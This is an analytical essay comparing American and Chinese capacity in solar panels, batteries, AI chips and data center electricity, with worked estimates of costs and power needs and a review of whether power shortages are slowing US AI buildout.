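Tesla has the most ambitious American plan, but it depends on the equipment China may restrict. Tesla aimed to have 100 GW a year of solar manufacturing capacity in the United States before 2028, according to an April 2026 Reuters story carried by WDEZ. Suzhou Maxwell, one of the Chinese companies it wanted to buy from, was seeking export approval at the time. Maxwell specializes in equipment for HJT cells, one of the designs in October's draft.

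The goal has already slipped. In August Tesla filed plans for a $10.1 billion factory near Houston, which it planned to finish in 2028 and start operating in 2029 (Cirrone, 2026, *Tesla files plans for proposed $10.1B Texas solar manufacturing plant*). By November Musk had confirmed the project and the company had begun groundwork. Tesla has also applied for a tax break on a separate $3.1 billion polysilicon plant, due by 2030 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *Tesla plans US$3.1 billion polysilicon facility in Texas by 2030*).

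SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, ordered a production line for HJT solar cells from the German company Singulus in November. The contract is worth a little over €60 million and the first line is due in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Singulus Secures SpaceX Solar Equipment Order Worth More Than €60 Million* (2026). Musk described it as an order for 100 GW a year, but at Chinese equipment prices €60 million would buy roughly 1 GW of yearly capacity. He also said the equipment was for Starmind, SpaceX's planned network of data centers in orbit, so the cells may add little power to the American grid.

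### Panels and batteries for a 1 GW data center

Casey Handmer, a physicist who founded the synthetic fuel company Terraform Industries, worked through the equipment for an off-grid site in Texas in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *China is killing the US on energy*. His target was "four nines" of reliability, or power 99.99% of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of outages a year. Scaled to 1 GW, his figures are:

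> panels for an average day = 1 GW ÷ 25% capacity factor = 4 GW
>
> panels for winter = 4 GW × 2.5 = 10 GW
>
> batteries = 1 GW × 24 hours = 24 GWh

The extra panels are for runs of overcast winter days. If 10 GW of panels average only 10% of capacity over an overcast week, they still supply an average of 1 GW. For most of the year, the site would have far more electricity than it could use.

Set against a year's manufacturing, one site needs:

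| | One 1 GW site | China's yearly output | American yearly capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels | 10 GW | 588 GW (58 sites) | 66 GW (6 sites) |
| Panels with domestic cells or thin film | 10 GW | 588 GW (58 sites) | about 17 GW (1 or 2 sites) |
| Batteries | 24 GWh | about 1,750 GWh (73 sites) | about 20 GWh (less than 1 site) |

Most of China's battery total is car batteries. Even so, China could equip dozens of these sites a year, while the United States would struggle to equip one without imported cells.

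Patel cited an estimate by the writer Austin Vernon that a site could manage with 60% fewer panels if backup generators supplied a tenth of its power in winter. The 1 GW site would then need about 4 GW of panels. American factories could equip about four such sites a year with panels made entirely from domestic cells or thin film, but there would still be too few batteries.

At SEIA's average price of $1.06 per watt for large solar farms with panels that follow the sun, the full 10 GW would cost $10.6 billion. Batteries at about $200 per kilowatt-hour would add $5 billion, bringing the total to about $15.6 billion. Patel guessed that the chips for 5 GW of data centers cost about $250 billion, or $50 billion per gigawatt, so the power supply would cost nearly a third as much as the chips for one gigawatt.

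### Handmer's case for solar

Handmer argues that solar can let the United States keep up with China in AI, because AI companies care far more about getting power soon than about its price. He estimates that electricity is about a tenth of the cost of running a model. He says gas turbine makers can't expand fast enough, but panels are much easier to make, and their price falls steeply as output grows. An off-grid site also avoids the wait for a grid connection, because it needs only an optical fiber cable from outside.

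He isn't worried about tariffs, and the figures support him. Ten gigawatts of panels would cost $800 million at the 8 cents per watt he gives as the untaxed price, and $3.8 billion at the new American minimum price of 38 cents. The $3 billion difference is about 6% of the cost of the chips.

Handmer's claims about speed are weaker. He thought the United States could build the whole chain, from raw silicon to panels, in two years or less if it spent freely. Panel assembly did grow by more than half in 2025. But silicon cell capacity had reached only 3.2 GW after more than three years of subsidies, and Tesla, with a determined owner and plenty of money, expects to take until 2029 for cells and 2030 for polysilicon. He also said the country was on track to make 100 GW of panels a year and that most data centers breaking ground in 2027 would run mainly on solar, but most on-site power that developers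 are planning still comes from gas.

Land is a bigger obstacle than Handmer suggests. He allows one acre per megawatt, or 10,000 acres (40 square kilometers) for the 10 GW of panels at the 1 GW site. At 25% efficiency, a megawatt of panels has a surface area of almost one acre, so his figure leaves no room between them. But a 25% capacity factor in Texas normally requires panels that turn to follow the sun, which need space between rows. With ordinary spacing, 10 GW would cover about 250 square kilometers. Texas has that much cheap, sunny land, and it costs little compared with the chips, but few single sites that large are available. Handmer replies that the land doesn't have to be contiguous.

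Handmer himself worries most about permits. He complained of federal environmental reviews that take four years. SEIA estimates that permitting trouble affects about 30% of solar projects at an early stage. Projects on private land in Texas avoid much of this, which is one reason he would build there.

Labor could limit how many sites developers can build at once. A site with ten gigawatts of solar needs about 17 million large panels, so crews would have to install more than 40,000 every working day to finish in 18 months. That is nearly a quarter as many panels as the United States now installs in a year, so building five such sites a year would require more than doubling the workforce or automating much of the work.

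Low winter output rules out purely solar sites in much of the country. Farther north, December days are shorter and cloudy spells last longer, so a site would need even more panels or have to burn gas for part of the year.

**Dependence on imports** is the objection most specific to the contest with China. Handmer expects a complete break in trade to hurt China more, because the United States could learn to make panels sooner than China could learn to make the most advanced chips. He estimated that the American solar industry was about five years behind China's. If China stopped selling panels and batteries, existing sites would keep running, since panels last for decades and need no fuel. But new construction would slow sharply for several years, possibly when AI companies most need the power.

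## Chips: how many each country has, and whether cheap power can make up for weaker ones

China makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries, but the United States has most of the world's AI chips. American export controls, which began in 2022, limit the chips China can buy and the machines it can use to make its own.

### How much computing each country has

Epoch AI has estimated national shares of AI computing in three ways. It compiled public data on more than 500 large GPU clusters, using the method described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). It later used customs records to trace where chips ended up, and summarized the results in *Geopolitics of AI*. Its *AI Chip Owners* data list chips under the companies that bought them, wherever the chips are. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) cites a very different estimate from the China Academy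 of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute.

| What the estimate measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of known GPU clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Chips by country, 2022 to 2026, from customs and production data | 72% | about 10% |
| Chips by owner, without smuggled ones | 71% (five companies, end of 2025) | about 11% (in gigawatts) |
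| CAICT's "intelligent computing capacity" | 31% | 39% |

The 11% is calculated from Epoch AI's ownership data in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. It overstates China's share of computing because Chinese chips do less work per watt.

CAICT seems to use a much broader category. As far as its method is known, it counts servers with any kind of accelerator, including small chips that analyze video from street cameras, and converts their speed to 32-bit arithmetic. AI models mostly use 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, where new chips have a larger lead over old ones. Nvidia's T4, a small chip from 2018, has about an eighth of an H100's rated speed at 32 bits but only a fifteenth at 8 bits. A country with many small, old chips therefore looks stronger on the 32-bit measure. CAICT's figure also seems to date from 2022 or 2023, before American companies bought most of the chips they now own.

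Epoch AI's cluster list may undercount China's computing, because it covers only a small part of the world's AI computing and Chinese owners disclose little. Federal Reserve staff (2026) who used the data warned that the Chinese figures include only verified systems and should be read as a lower bound. But the customs estimate doesn't depend on companies announcing their clusters, and it gives China an even smaller share.

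Both methods could miss some smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimated smuggling from allegations about chips leaving legal supply chains, then from the sellers and volumes on China's resale market, and the two results overlapped. Its median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records also suggest that the flow is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

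The median estimate of smuggled chips would be about a third of China's AI computing, which puts China's total at about 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI put the world total at around 20 million in May 2026. CAICT's estimate that China has 39% of the world total would mean nearly 8 million, four times what the known sources of supply can explain. Even at the top of the smuggling range, China would have about 3 million, or 14% of the world total. The best estimate is that the United States has about seven times as much AI computing inside its borders as China does.

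Chinese companies also rent computing abroad, which counts toward another country's total. Renting gives them access to better chips, but those chips run on Malaysian or American electricity, so China's power surplus doesn't help.

### Chinese chip output

Huawei is China's largest maker of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. It shipped 507,000 of them in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, according to SemiAnalysis. For 2026, Epoch AI expects 1.5 million:

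- 750,000 of the new Ascend 950PR, which uses slower memory that Chinese companies can make in large numbers
- 430,000 of the older 910C, with foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or that smugglers supplied
- 320,000 of the 950DT, with faster memory, three-quarters of it Chinese and the rest smuggled

Huawei's chips together amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's range, that share would reach 6%.

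The number of chips Huawei produced nearly doubled in 2026, but their total computing power rose by about 60% because the newer chip is slower. The 950 has about half the speed of an H100, while the 910C it replaces has more than three-quarters. On those figures, Huawei's 2025 output was equivalent to roughly 550,000 H100s.

Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the new chip smaller because of **manufacturing yield**, the share of chips that work. Many of the 910C's processors reportedly came from TSMC in Taiwan, but Huawei now depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. It has to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which makes defects more likely. If defects fall at random, a simple formula gives the yield:

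> share of working dies = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

Huawei's 910C chip uses two dies, or single pieces of silicon, of about 6.65 cm² each, and its 950 uses two of about 4 cm². At an illustrative rate of 0.2 defects per cm², 26% of the larger dies would work, compared with 45% of the smaller ones. A wafer of the smaller dies would therefore yield about 70% more usable silicon, which helps explain why Huawei accepted a slower chip in the 950.

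**High-bandwidth memory** (HBM) is an even tighter limit. It consists of stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. That was enough for one to two million Ascend chips, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggled memory and on Chinese makers, mainly CXMT.

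CXMT is expanding, but Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 may be too optimistic. It includes enough Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for about 240,000 chips, but *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was producing HBM in volume by late November. Huawei is shipping HBM under its own name but hasn't said who makes it.

Prices also point to a shortage. In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card, 20 to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Its rival Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30%. Huawei has said demand for its AI chips exceeds supply, according to a Reuters report listed in Lockwood's reference notes on the Ascend line.

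Besides Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and several smaller Chinese companies design AI chips, and Sugon opened a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made accelerator cards in Zhengzhou in the summer of 2026. There are few comparable estimates for these companies. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets three-quarters of CXMT's HBM in 2026, which would limit how many chips the others can make. If the others together add half as much computing power as Huawei, Chinese companies, including Huawei, will make about 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

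### Imports under the current export rules

For much of 2026, China could also buy some Nvidia chips legally. In January the US government began considering applications to export the H200, which has the same computing speed as the H100 but more memory. Nvidia sent the chips through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

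China's government, which wants companies to buy Chinese chips, also limited the imports. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August. The American licenses allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped selling them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the halt on 17 November without explaining it or saying whether it was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before. The US government had issued new export rules on 16 November.

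Nvidia's $2.4 billion in limited sales to China in one quarter would equal about 90,000 H200s at an assumed $27,000 each, or a tenth of Huawei's output for the whole year. Nvidia's forecast includes no further sales to China, so the country's supply in the coming months will consist of its own chips and smuggled ones.

### China's yearly chip supply in gigawatts

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much power Ascend chips need. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses company disclosures and satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of computing equipment. That is 2.1 kilowatts (kW) per H100-equivalent. Cooling and electrical losses add about a fifth if the site meets the government's efficiency rule, which brings the total to 2.5 kW.

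> power for Huawei's 2026 output = 880,000 × 2.5 kW = 2.2 GW

The new chips may need more power. Epoch AI projects that a Horinger building with 950DT chips will add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 MW, or 3.6 kW per H100-equivalent before cooling. If all the 950s need that much, Huawei's 2026 output would need about 3.2 GW. Adding the other Chinese makers' chips brings the total to between 3 and 5 GW. The H200s from the autumn would add only about 0.15 GW, even if all of them were in mainland China.

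After meeting growth in other demand, the power plants China added in 2025 left about 60 GW of average output for data centers, at least 12 times what a year's supply of Chinese chips would draw. That would be enough even if chip output were five times the estimate. Nationally, China would run out of chips long before it ran out of electricity. A particular site may still have to wait for its grid connection, and demand on a windless winter evening is harder to meet than the yearly average.

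### What the 800 TWh forecast counts

China's National Energy Administration seems to expect a much larger load. It forecasts 800 TWh in 2030 (91 GW on average) but did not define which facilities that includes. The forecast most likely covers data centers of every kind. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), a Global Times article, reports that Chinese computing centers used about 170 TWh in 2025 and treats that figure and the forecast as one series. Online shopping, payments, video and government records account for much of the 2025 use.

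AI chips probably account for less than a quarter. The world's AI chips would need roughly 30 GW. China's 11% share of that is 3.3 GW, and smuggled chips would add about 1.1 GW. Running at full power all year, China's chips, including the smuggled ones, would use about 39 TWh.

To reach 800 TWh a year, computing would have to use another 630 TWh, or 72 GW on average. If AI accounted for all of the growth, China would need about 29 million more H100-equivalents, at 2.5 kW each. That is over 30 times Huawei's output in 2026, and the number would be higher if the chips were more efficient. The forecast therefore assumes that either ordinary computing will grow fast or the chip supply will increase enormously. Epoch AI considers such an increase in supply possible by 2030 only on optimistic assumptions about memory.

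Other forecasts are lower. Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings* gives 479 TWh for Chinese data centers in 2030, and the brokerage Bernstein expects them to use 3% of the country's electricity, or about 400 TWh. Li reports that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's reference case for American data centers is 649 TWh in 2030. It would be surprising if China used more electricity for computing than the United States while it had a seventh of the AI chips. An energy ministry still has good reason to plan for a high figure, since China can find other uses for power plants that data centers don't need.

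The bank Macquarie estimated that by 2030 China's AI sector will need new power equal to 1 to 5% of what the country added over the previous five years, compared with 50 to 70% for the United States. China added about 1,700 GW of capacity from 2021 to 2025, so its AI sector would need roughly 17 to 85 GW. Even the official forecast falls within that range.

### Computing per watt

With so much power available, Huawei can use it inefficiently. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910C chips so that they work almost like one machine. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 does the same with 72 chips. The table's figures come from *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, published by Tom's Hardware. A petaflop here is a quadrillion 16-bit calculations a second.

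| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Computing | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| Computing per kW | 0.54 petaflops | 1.24 petaflops |

Huawei's system does 1.7 times as much computing as Nvidia's but uses 3.9 times as much power, so Nvidia's does 2.3 times as much computing per watt. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) put the ratio at 2.6 in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*.

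Actual data centers show about the same gap. In December 2025, OpenAI's Abilene site was running about 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on just over 200 MW, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Each of those chips does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so the site needs about 0.8 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with 2.1 kW at Horinger.

Part of the gap comes from SMIC's larger transistors, which use more energy per calculation. The rest comes from connecting the many chips Huawei uses to make up for each one being weaker. Nvidia's 72 chips fit in one rack and communicate over copper cables, while Huawei's fill 16 racks and need optical links, with 14 transceivers per chip.

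The efficiency gap is probably widening. Nvidia says its new Rubin generation does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous one, though companies usually choose favorable tasks for such comparisons. Huawei announced the speed and memory of its next systems but not their energy efficiency, according to a Weijin Research analysis that Rui Ma published in translation as *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*.

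### Electricity prices and subsidies

Estimates of how much less Chinese data centers pay for electricity range from 30% to two-thirds.

| Source of the estimate | China, per kWh | Compared with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America, average industrial bills | about 6.4 cents | 30% less |
| Weijin Research, subsidized sites in computing hubs | under 5.6 cents (0.4 yuan) | about 40% less |
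| The Washington Post, data centers | about 3 cents | about two-thirds less |

Reuters reported the Bank of America figure, and Zheng (2026) relayed the Washington Post's figure in *Electricity may shift balance of power in AI race*. The table converts the bank's percentage using Weijin's figure of 9.1 cents for the American price.

These estimates mostly describe different customers. Industrial power in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia costs about 30% less than on the coast, and those provinces also subsidize data centers that use Chinese chips. Press reports in November 2025 said that the subsidies cut some bills by up to half and that sites with foreign chips did not qualify. Half of a typical price in western China would be close to 3 cents, so the Washington Post's figure is plausible for a subsidized site there. A data center near Shanghai pays much more.

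The subsidies make up for some of the cost of using inefficient chips. Weijin calculated that a Chinese site paying 5.6 cents spends about 40% more on electricity per calculation than an American site. (One passage of the translation gives this as "140% more," which doesn't match the figures.) At 3 cents, the Chinese site would spend less than the American one. With Nvidia's chips 2.6 times as efficient, the two would spend the same at a Chinese price of about 3.5 cents.

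### What an hour of computing costs

Electricity is only part of the cost of computing, and usually a small part. For a simple comparison, assume that a chip runs constantly for four years, or about 35,000 hours:

> cost per hour = (chip price ÷ 35,000) + (kW × electricity price)

Nvidia's B300 does the work of about 2.5 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI puts its price at roughly $40,000. Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT, before the price rise reported in September. The calculation uses the power needs of the Abilene and Horinger sites and adds a fifth for cooling and losses in both countries.

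| Per H100-equivalent | Nvidia in the United States | Huawei in China, $20,000 chip | Huawei in China, September price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip price | $16,000 | $40,000 | $74,500 |
| Chip cost per hour | 46 cents | 114 cents | 213 cents |
| Power needed | 1.0 kW | 2.5 kW | 2.5 kW |
| Electricity price per kWh | 9.1 cents | 5.6 cents | 5.6 cents |
| Electricity cost per hour | 9 cents | 14 cents | 14 cents |
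| **Total per hour** | **55 cents** | **128 cents** | **227 cents** |
| Electricity's share | 16% | 11% | 6% |

At 3 cents per kWh, the Huawei chip's electricity cost falls to about 8 cents an hour, slightly below the American figure, so cheap power can offset the chip's inefficiency. But even if electricity in China were free, computing on the $20,000 Huawei chip would cost twice as much as on the Nvidia chip running on American power.

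The memory shortage affects costs much more than the subsidies do. Cutting the price of electricity from 6 to 3 cents saves about 8 cents an hour, while the rise in the 950DT's price over the summer added 35 to 71 cents an hour.

This rough comparison leaves out servers, networks and buildings. Including them would reduce electricity's share in both countries. The last column probably exaggerates the gap, because the September price may cover more equipment than the chip alone and more expensive memory raises Nvidia's costs too. Huawei also hasn't published enough about the 950's power use, and using Epoch AI's projection for Horinger would raise the Chinese electricity cost by about 70%.

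Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a chip can write a reply to a user. The 950DT offers as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300 at a price of $20,000, and about half as much at the September price. Huawei's disadvantage may therefore be smaller than the table suggests for companies that mainly run finished models. For training, it may be larger than the table suggests, because Huawei's software is less mature. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

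The economist Andy Xie (2026), in *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*, argues the opposite. He expects AI models to become interchangeable, like steel, so that the cheapest producer wins, and he calls electricity the main cost of AI services. Current prices contradict his claim about electricity costs. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, a 100 MW American data center earns nearly $200 million a month when it opens, while its electricity, at 9.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, would cost under $7 million. They estimate that doubling the price of electricity would reduce the site's lifetime value of about $10 billion by $441 million.

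Xie's argument would be stronger if chips became much cheaper. Nvidia keeps roughly three-quarters of its revenue after manufacturing costs. If competition forced it to sell at cost, the chip in the American column would cost about 11 cents an hour, and electricity would be nearly half the total. China's cheap power would then be a real commercial advantage if its own chips also became cheap and plentiful. The price of power also matters more for old chips. Once a company has paid for a chip, it makes sense to keep running it as long as the work earns more than the electricity and upkeep cost, so cheap power lets companies use inefficient chips for longer.

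### Why more electricity can't replace missing chips

Cheap power lowers the cost of running chips, but China's main problem is that it has too few of them. If the United States gets 72% of Nvidia's 2026 output, in line with its share since 2022, it will add about 17 million H100-equivalents, before counting Google's and Amazon's own chips. To match that, China would need nearly 30 million of Huawei's Ascend chips and about 42 GW to run them. The power plants it added in 2025 could supply all of that electricity, but Huawei is making only 1.5 million of the chips.

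Huang's claim that China can run more of its weaker chips in empty data centers is half right. Many data centers in western China have spare room, and a CloudMatrix system, which uses 384 weaker chips, can outperform a system with fewer, stronger ones. But Huawei's entire 2026 output would fill about 3,900 of these systems, leaving no chips for smaller customers.

China's data center construction so far is more consistent with a shortage of chips than a shortage of power. Bernstein found that China had lagged the United States in opening data centers and bringing computing online, despite its cheaper electricity. It expects Chinese companies to invest $147 billion in AI in 2027, less than analysts expect Amazon alone to invest in total. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest AI data center in the world.

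China's chip shortage may not last. A Bernstein analyst expected the country's supply of less powerful chips, which companies use to run finished models, to exceed demand by 2028. He made that forecast before the memory shortage drove up prices in 2026, and it doesn't cover the high-end chips used for training, which remain scarce.

A change in export policy would help Chinese AI far more than another year of record power construction. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200s exported from the United States to China in 2026 would have provided more computing than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The chips would have more than doubled the country's AI computing. At 1.7 kW each, they would have needed about 5 GW, which the power plants China added in 2025 could supply with about 55 GW to spare.

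## Whether a power shortage is slowing AI in the United States

American companies own most of the world's AI chips, so a power shortage would hurt them more than it would hurt Chinese companies, either by leaving chips in storage or by making it pointless to order new ones. Analysts disagree about whether this is happening. Some call electricity the tightest limit on American AI. Others think the shortage of power raises costs and delays some sites, but the supply of chips determines the overall pace.

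### The case that power is the limit

CSIS argued in 2025 that electricity was the binding constraint, since developers choose sites mainly by how soon they can get power and care less about its price. xAI's rented turbines in Memphis, for example, cost far more to run than a large power plant. CSIS also wrote that the biggest cloud companies couldn't get enough electricity for the chips they already had.

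Several chief executives also describe energy as a limit on AI. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy, and Sam Altman told Congress that energy would limit how abundant AI becomes, as Works in Progress reported. OpenAI made the same case in a letter asking the White House for 100 GW of new capacity a year. These companies would gain from faster permits and federal support, so they have a reason to stress the problem. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had less to gain when he said in late 2025 that he had chips in storage that he couldn't plug in. But he was short of finished buildings with power, and a lack of electricity is only one possible cause of that shortage.

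The bank Morgan Stanley has put a number on the shortage. It expects American data centers to be 32 GW short of power from 2026 to 2028, or 34% of what they need, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* (2026). Those two figures imply the rest:

> power needed for new chips = 32 GW ÷ 34% = 94 GW
>
> power available = 94 GW − 32 GW = 62 GW, or about 21 GW a year

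The available power includes about 19 GW from on-site turbines and engines and 6 GW from fuel cells, according to 李 in *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险”*. The gap is the difference between two forecasts, so it would shrink if chip makers sold less than the bank expects. It may also leave few chips idle. Bryant (2026) notes in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* that Amazon typically buys servers only a few months before a data center opens. Companies that order this way would respond to a shortage by buying fewer chips.

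The insurance broker Howden found that power to data centers has grown by 19% a year since 2000 and grid capacity by only 2%, as reported in *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026). The gap between these rates overstates the strain on the grid, because data centers took only about 5% of grid capacity in 2025. Growth of 19% from that level equals about 1% of the whole grid, less than the 2% the grid adds each year. Data centers become a problem for the grid when they grow much faster than 19% a year, as AI sites now do, or when other customers also need the new capacity.

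### Delayed and cancelled projects

The best-known estimate of delays comes from the data firm Sightline Climate (2026), which in early 2026 counted about 16 GW of data centers due to open worldwide that year, with only 5 GW under construction. Since construction usually takes 12 to 18 months, the firm expected many of the others to be late. It had also found delays in 26% of the capacity due in 2025. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that up to half of the year's projects could be delayed. Other outlets later reported this as half of American data centers facing delay or cancellation.

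SemiAnalysis disputed that claim in June in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). Sightline had counted about 12 GW of American capacity due in 2026 and 5 GW under construction, but SemiAnalysis reported that satellite images showed the two largest cloud companies alone building more than 5 GW. Many of the missing projects were little more than press releases from inexperienced developers and could never have opened in 2026.

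Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by about 1% for North American sites that the big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites that other companies build and lease out. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts and so has an interest in defending them, but it checks individual sites more closely than Sightline appears to.

The news got worse in the autumn. At least 47 large American projects had been late, withdrawn or refused approval during the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in 정's *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (2026). Oracle's 1.3 GW site in Wisconsin may not get full power until October 2028, or even spring 2029, because the approval process for its transmission had to restart. In November, Morgan Stanley estimated that about 5 GW of American capacity could slip by a year, to 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan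 Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026). Most of these setbacks affect later years, so SemiAnalysis could still be right about 2026.

Power doesn't explain all the delays. OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand their Abilene site from 1.2 GW to 2 GW because of financing disputes and OpenAI's changing demand forecasts, according to Sightline Climate. In New Jersey, a new developer promised the cloud company Nebius 50 MW in four months but took ten or eleven, by SemiAnalysis's estimate. Suppliers delivered late, and the electrical and cooling equipment took longer to install than planned. First-time developers account for almost half of planned American capacity, according to BloombergNEF figures that Bryant cited, so more such delays are likely.

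### Epoch AI's calculation for 2030

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argues that the United States can find the power it needs for AI. It assumes that American AI will need about 100 GW by 2030, more than its expected range of 30 to 80 GW, and estimates how much each power source could supply.

GE Vernova and Siemens Energy planned to make more than 200 GW of gas turbines through 2030, not counting Mitsubishi's production. But the United States accounted for only 20 to 40% of the makers' revenue, and planners count about 80% of a gas plant's capacity as firm. Even if 40% of the 200 GW went to the United States, it would provide 64 GW of firm capacity, which AI would have to share with other customers.

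Turbine output has also fallen short of Epoch AI's figures, which implied 42 GW from the two companies in 2026. The companies' recent shipments and targets suggest 27 to 36 GW.

Epoch AI assumed that developers would install 40 GW of solar panels a year for five years, then divided the 200 GW total by five to get 40 GW of usable power. Developers are still installing panels at about that rate, according to industry figures. But the conversion is weak because it gives average output, while the gas estimate uses firm capacity. At the 13% credit PJM gives solar, 200 GW of panels would provide only 26 GW of firm capacity.

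Batteries can move some solar power to the evening. Epoch AI thought battery capacity could reach 100 GW by 2030 if the country kept adding about 20 GW a year. Developers are adding about that much, so this part of the estimate has been accurate so far.

**Flexible load** is potentially the largest source of additional power. Epoch AI used a Duke University estimate that data centers could draw 76 to 126 GW from existing plants if they cut back at peak times. Few have formally agreed to do this. Google had signed agreements in Indiana and Tennessee by the time Epoch AI wrote, and the Southwest Power Pool now offers a service for flexible loads. But PJM, the region with the most data centers, still has no general arrangement for them.

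Not counting flexible load or batteries, gas and solar would provide about 90 GW of firm capacity by 2030, and other customers would want much of it. So the calculation works only if data centers cut back at peak times or install many of their own batteries and generators.

Epoch AI and Morgan Stanley disagree less about supply than their conclusions suggest. The United States had roughly 20 GW of AI data centers at the end of 2025, so reaching 100 GW by 2030 would take about 16 GW a year. Morgan Stanley expects developers to find about 21 GW a year through 2028. They differ more on demand. Morgan Stanley expects chips sold by 2028 to need almost as much power as Epoch AI assumed for all American AI in 2030.

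Epoch AI also predicted that power would delay construction by months rather than years, because chips cost about ten times as much as the electricity to run them. Companies that can afford the chips can afford expensive power. Their continued turbine orders despite steep price rises support this, though paying more has mostly moved them up the queue for turbines. The prediction seems right for most sites under construction in 2026, but some will be delayed longer, as the Oracle site in Wisconsin shows.

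### Chips became scarce again in 2026

In March 2026, SemiAnalysis concluded that chips had replaced power and data centers as the main limit on AI. TSMC's 3-nanometer factories, which make most of the newest AI chips, were on course to run above their rated capacity by the second half of the year. According to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), TSMC would not have enough factory space to meet demand for another two years, and memory was also scarce.

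Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same month that chips were the biggest bottleneck. He argued that there are many ways to generate power but very few substitutes for advanced chips. Looking beyond the three big turbine makers, he counted 16 suppliers of gas-fired power equipment, including ship engines and fuel cells. He expects about half of the data center capacity added near the end of the decade to have on-site power. Doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running an H100 from about $1.40 to $1.50 an hour, while some AI companies were paying up to $2.40 an hour to rent one.

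Dylan Patel expected American companies to add about 20 GW of data center capacity in 2026, counting only the power for computing equipment. An estimate based on chip output is similar. If 17 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia's 2026 output go to the United States, they will need about 14 GW at about 0.8 kW each, before counting Google's and Amazon's own chips. Forecasts from S&P Global (2026) imply that data centers in Virginia and Texas together will add about 7 GW of electricity demand in 2026. But these figures are forecasts or counts of chips produced, so they don't measure how many new chips companies have switched on.

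By the autumn, opinion had shifted back toward seeing power as a constraint. Morgan Stanley's analysts wrote that factories were making more chips than there were places to put them. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, and Hock Tan, chief executive of the chip company Broadcom, both said power had become harder to arrange than chips or memory, according to 李. 卜 reported in *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用* that Nvidia had also told investors that shortages of land, power, buildings or capital could hurt its results.

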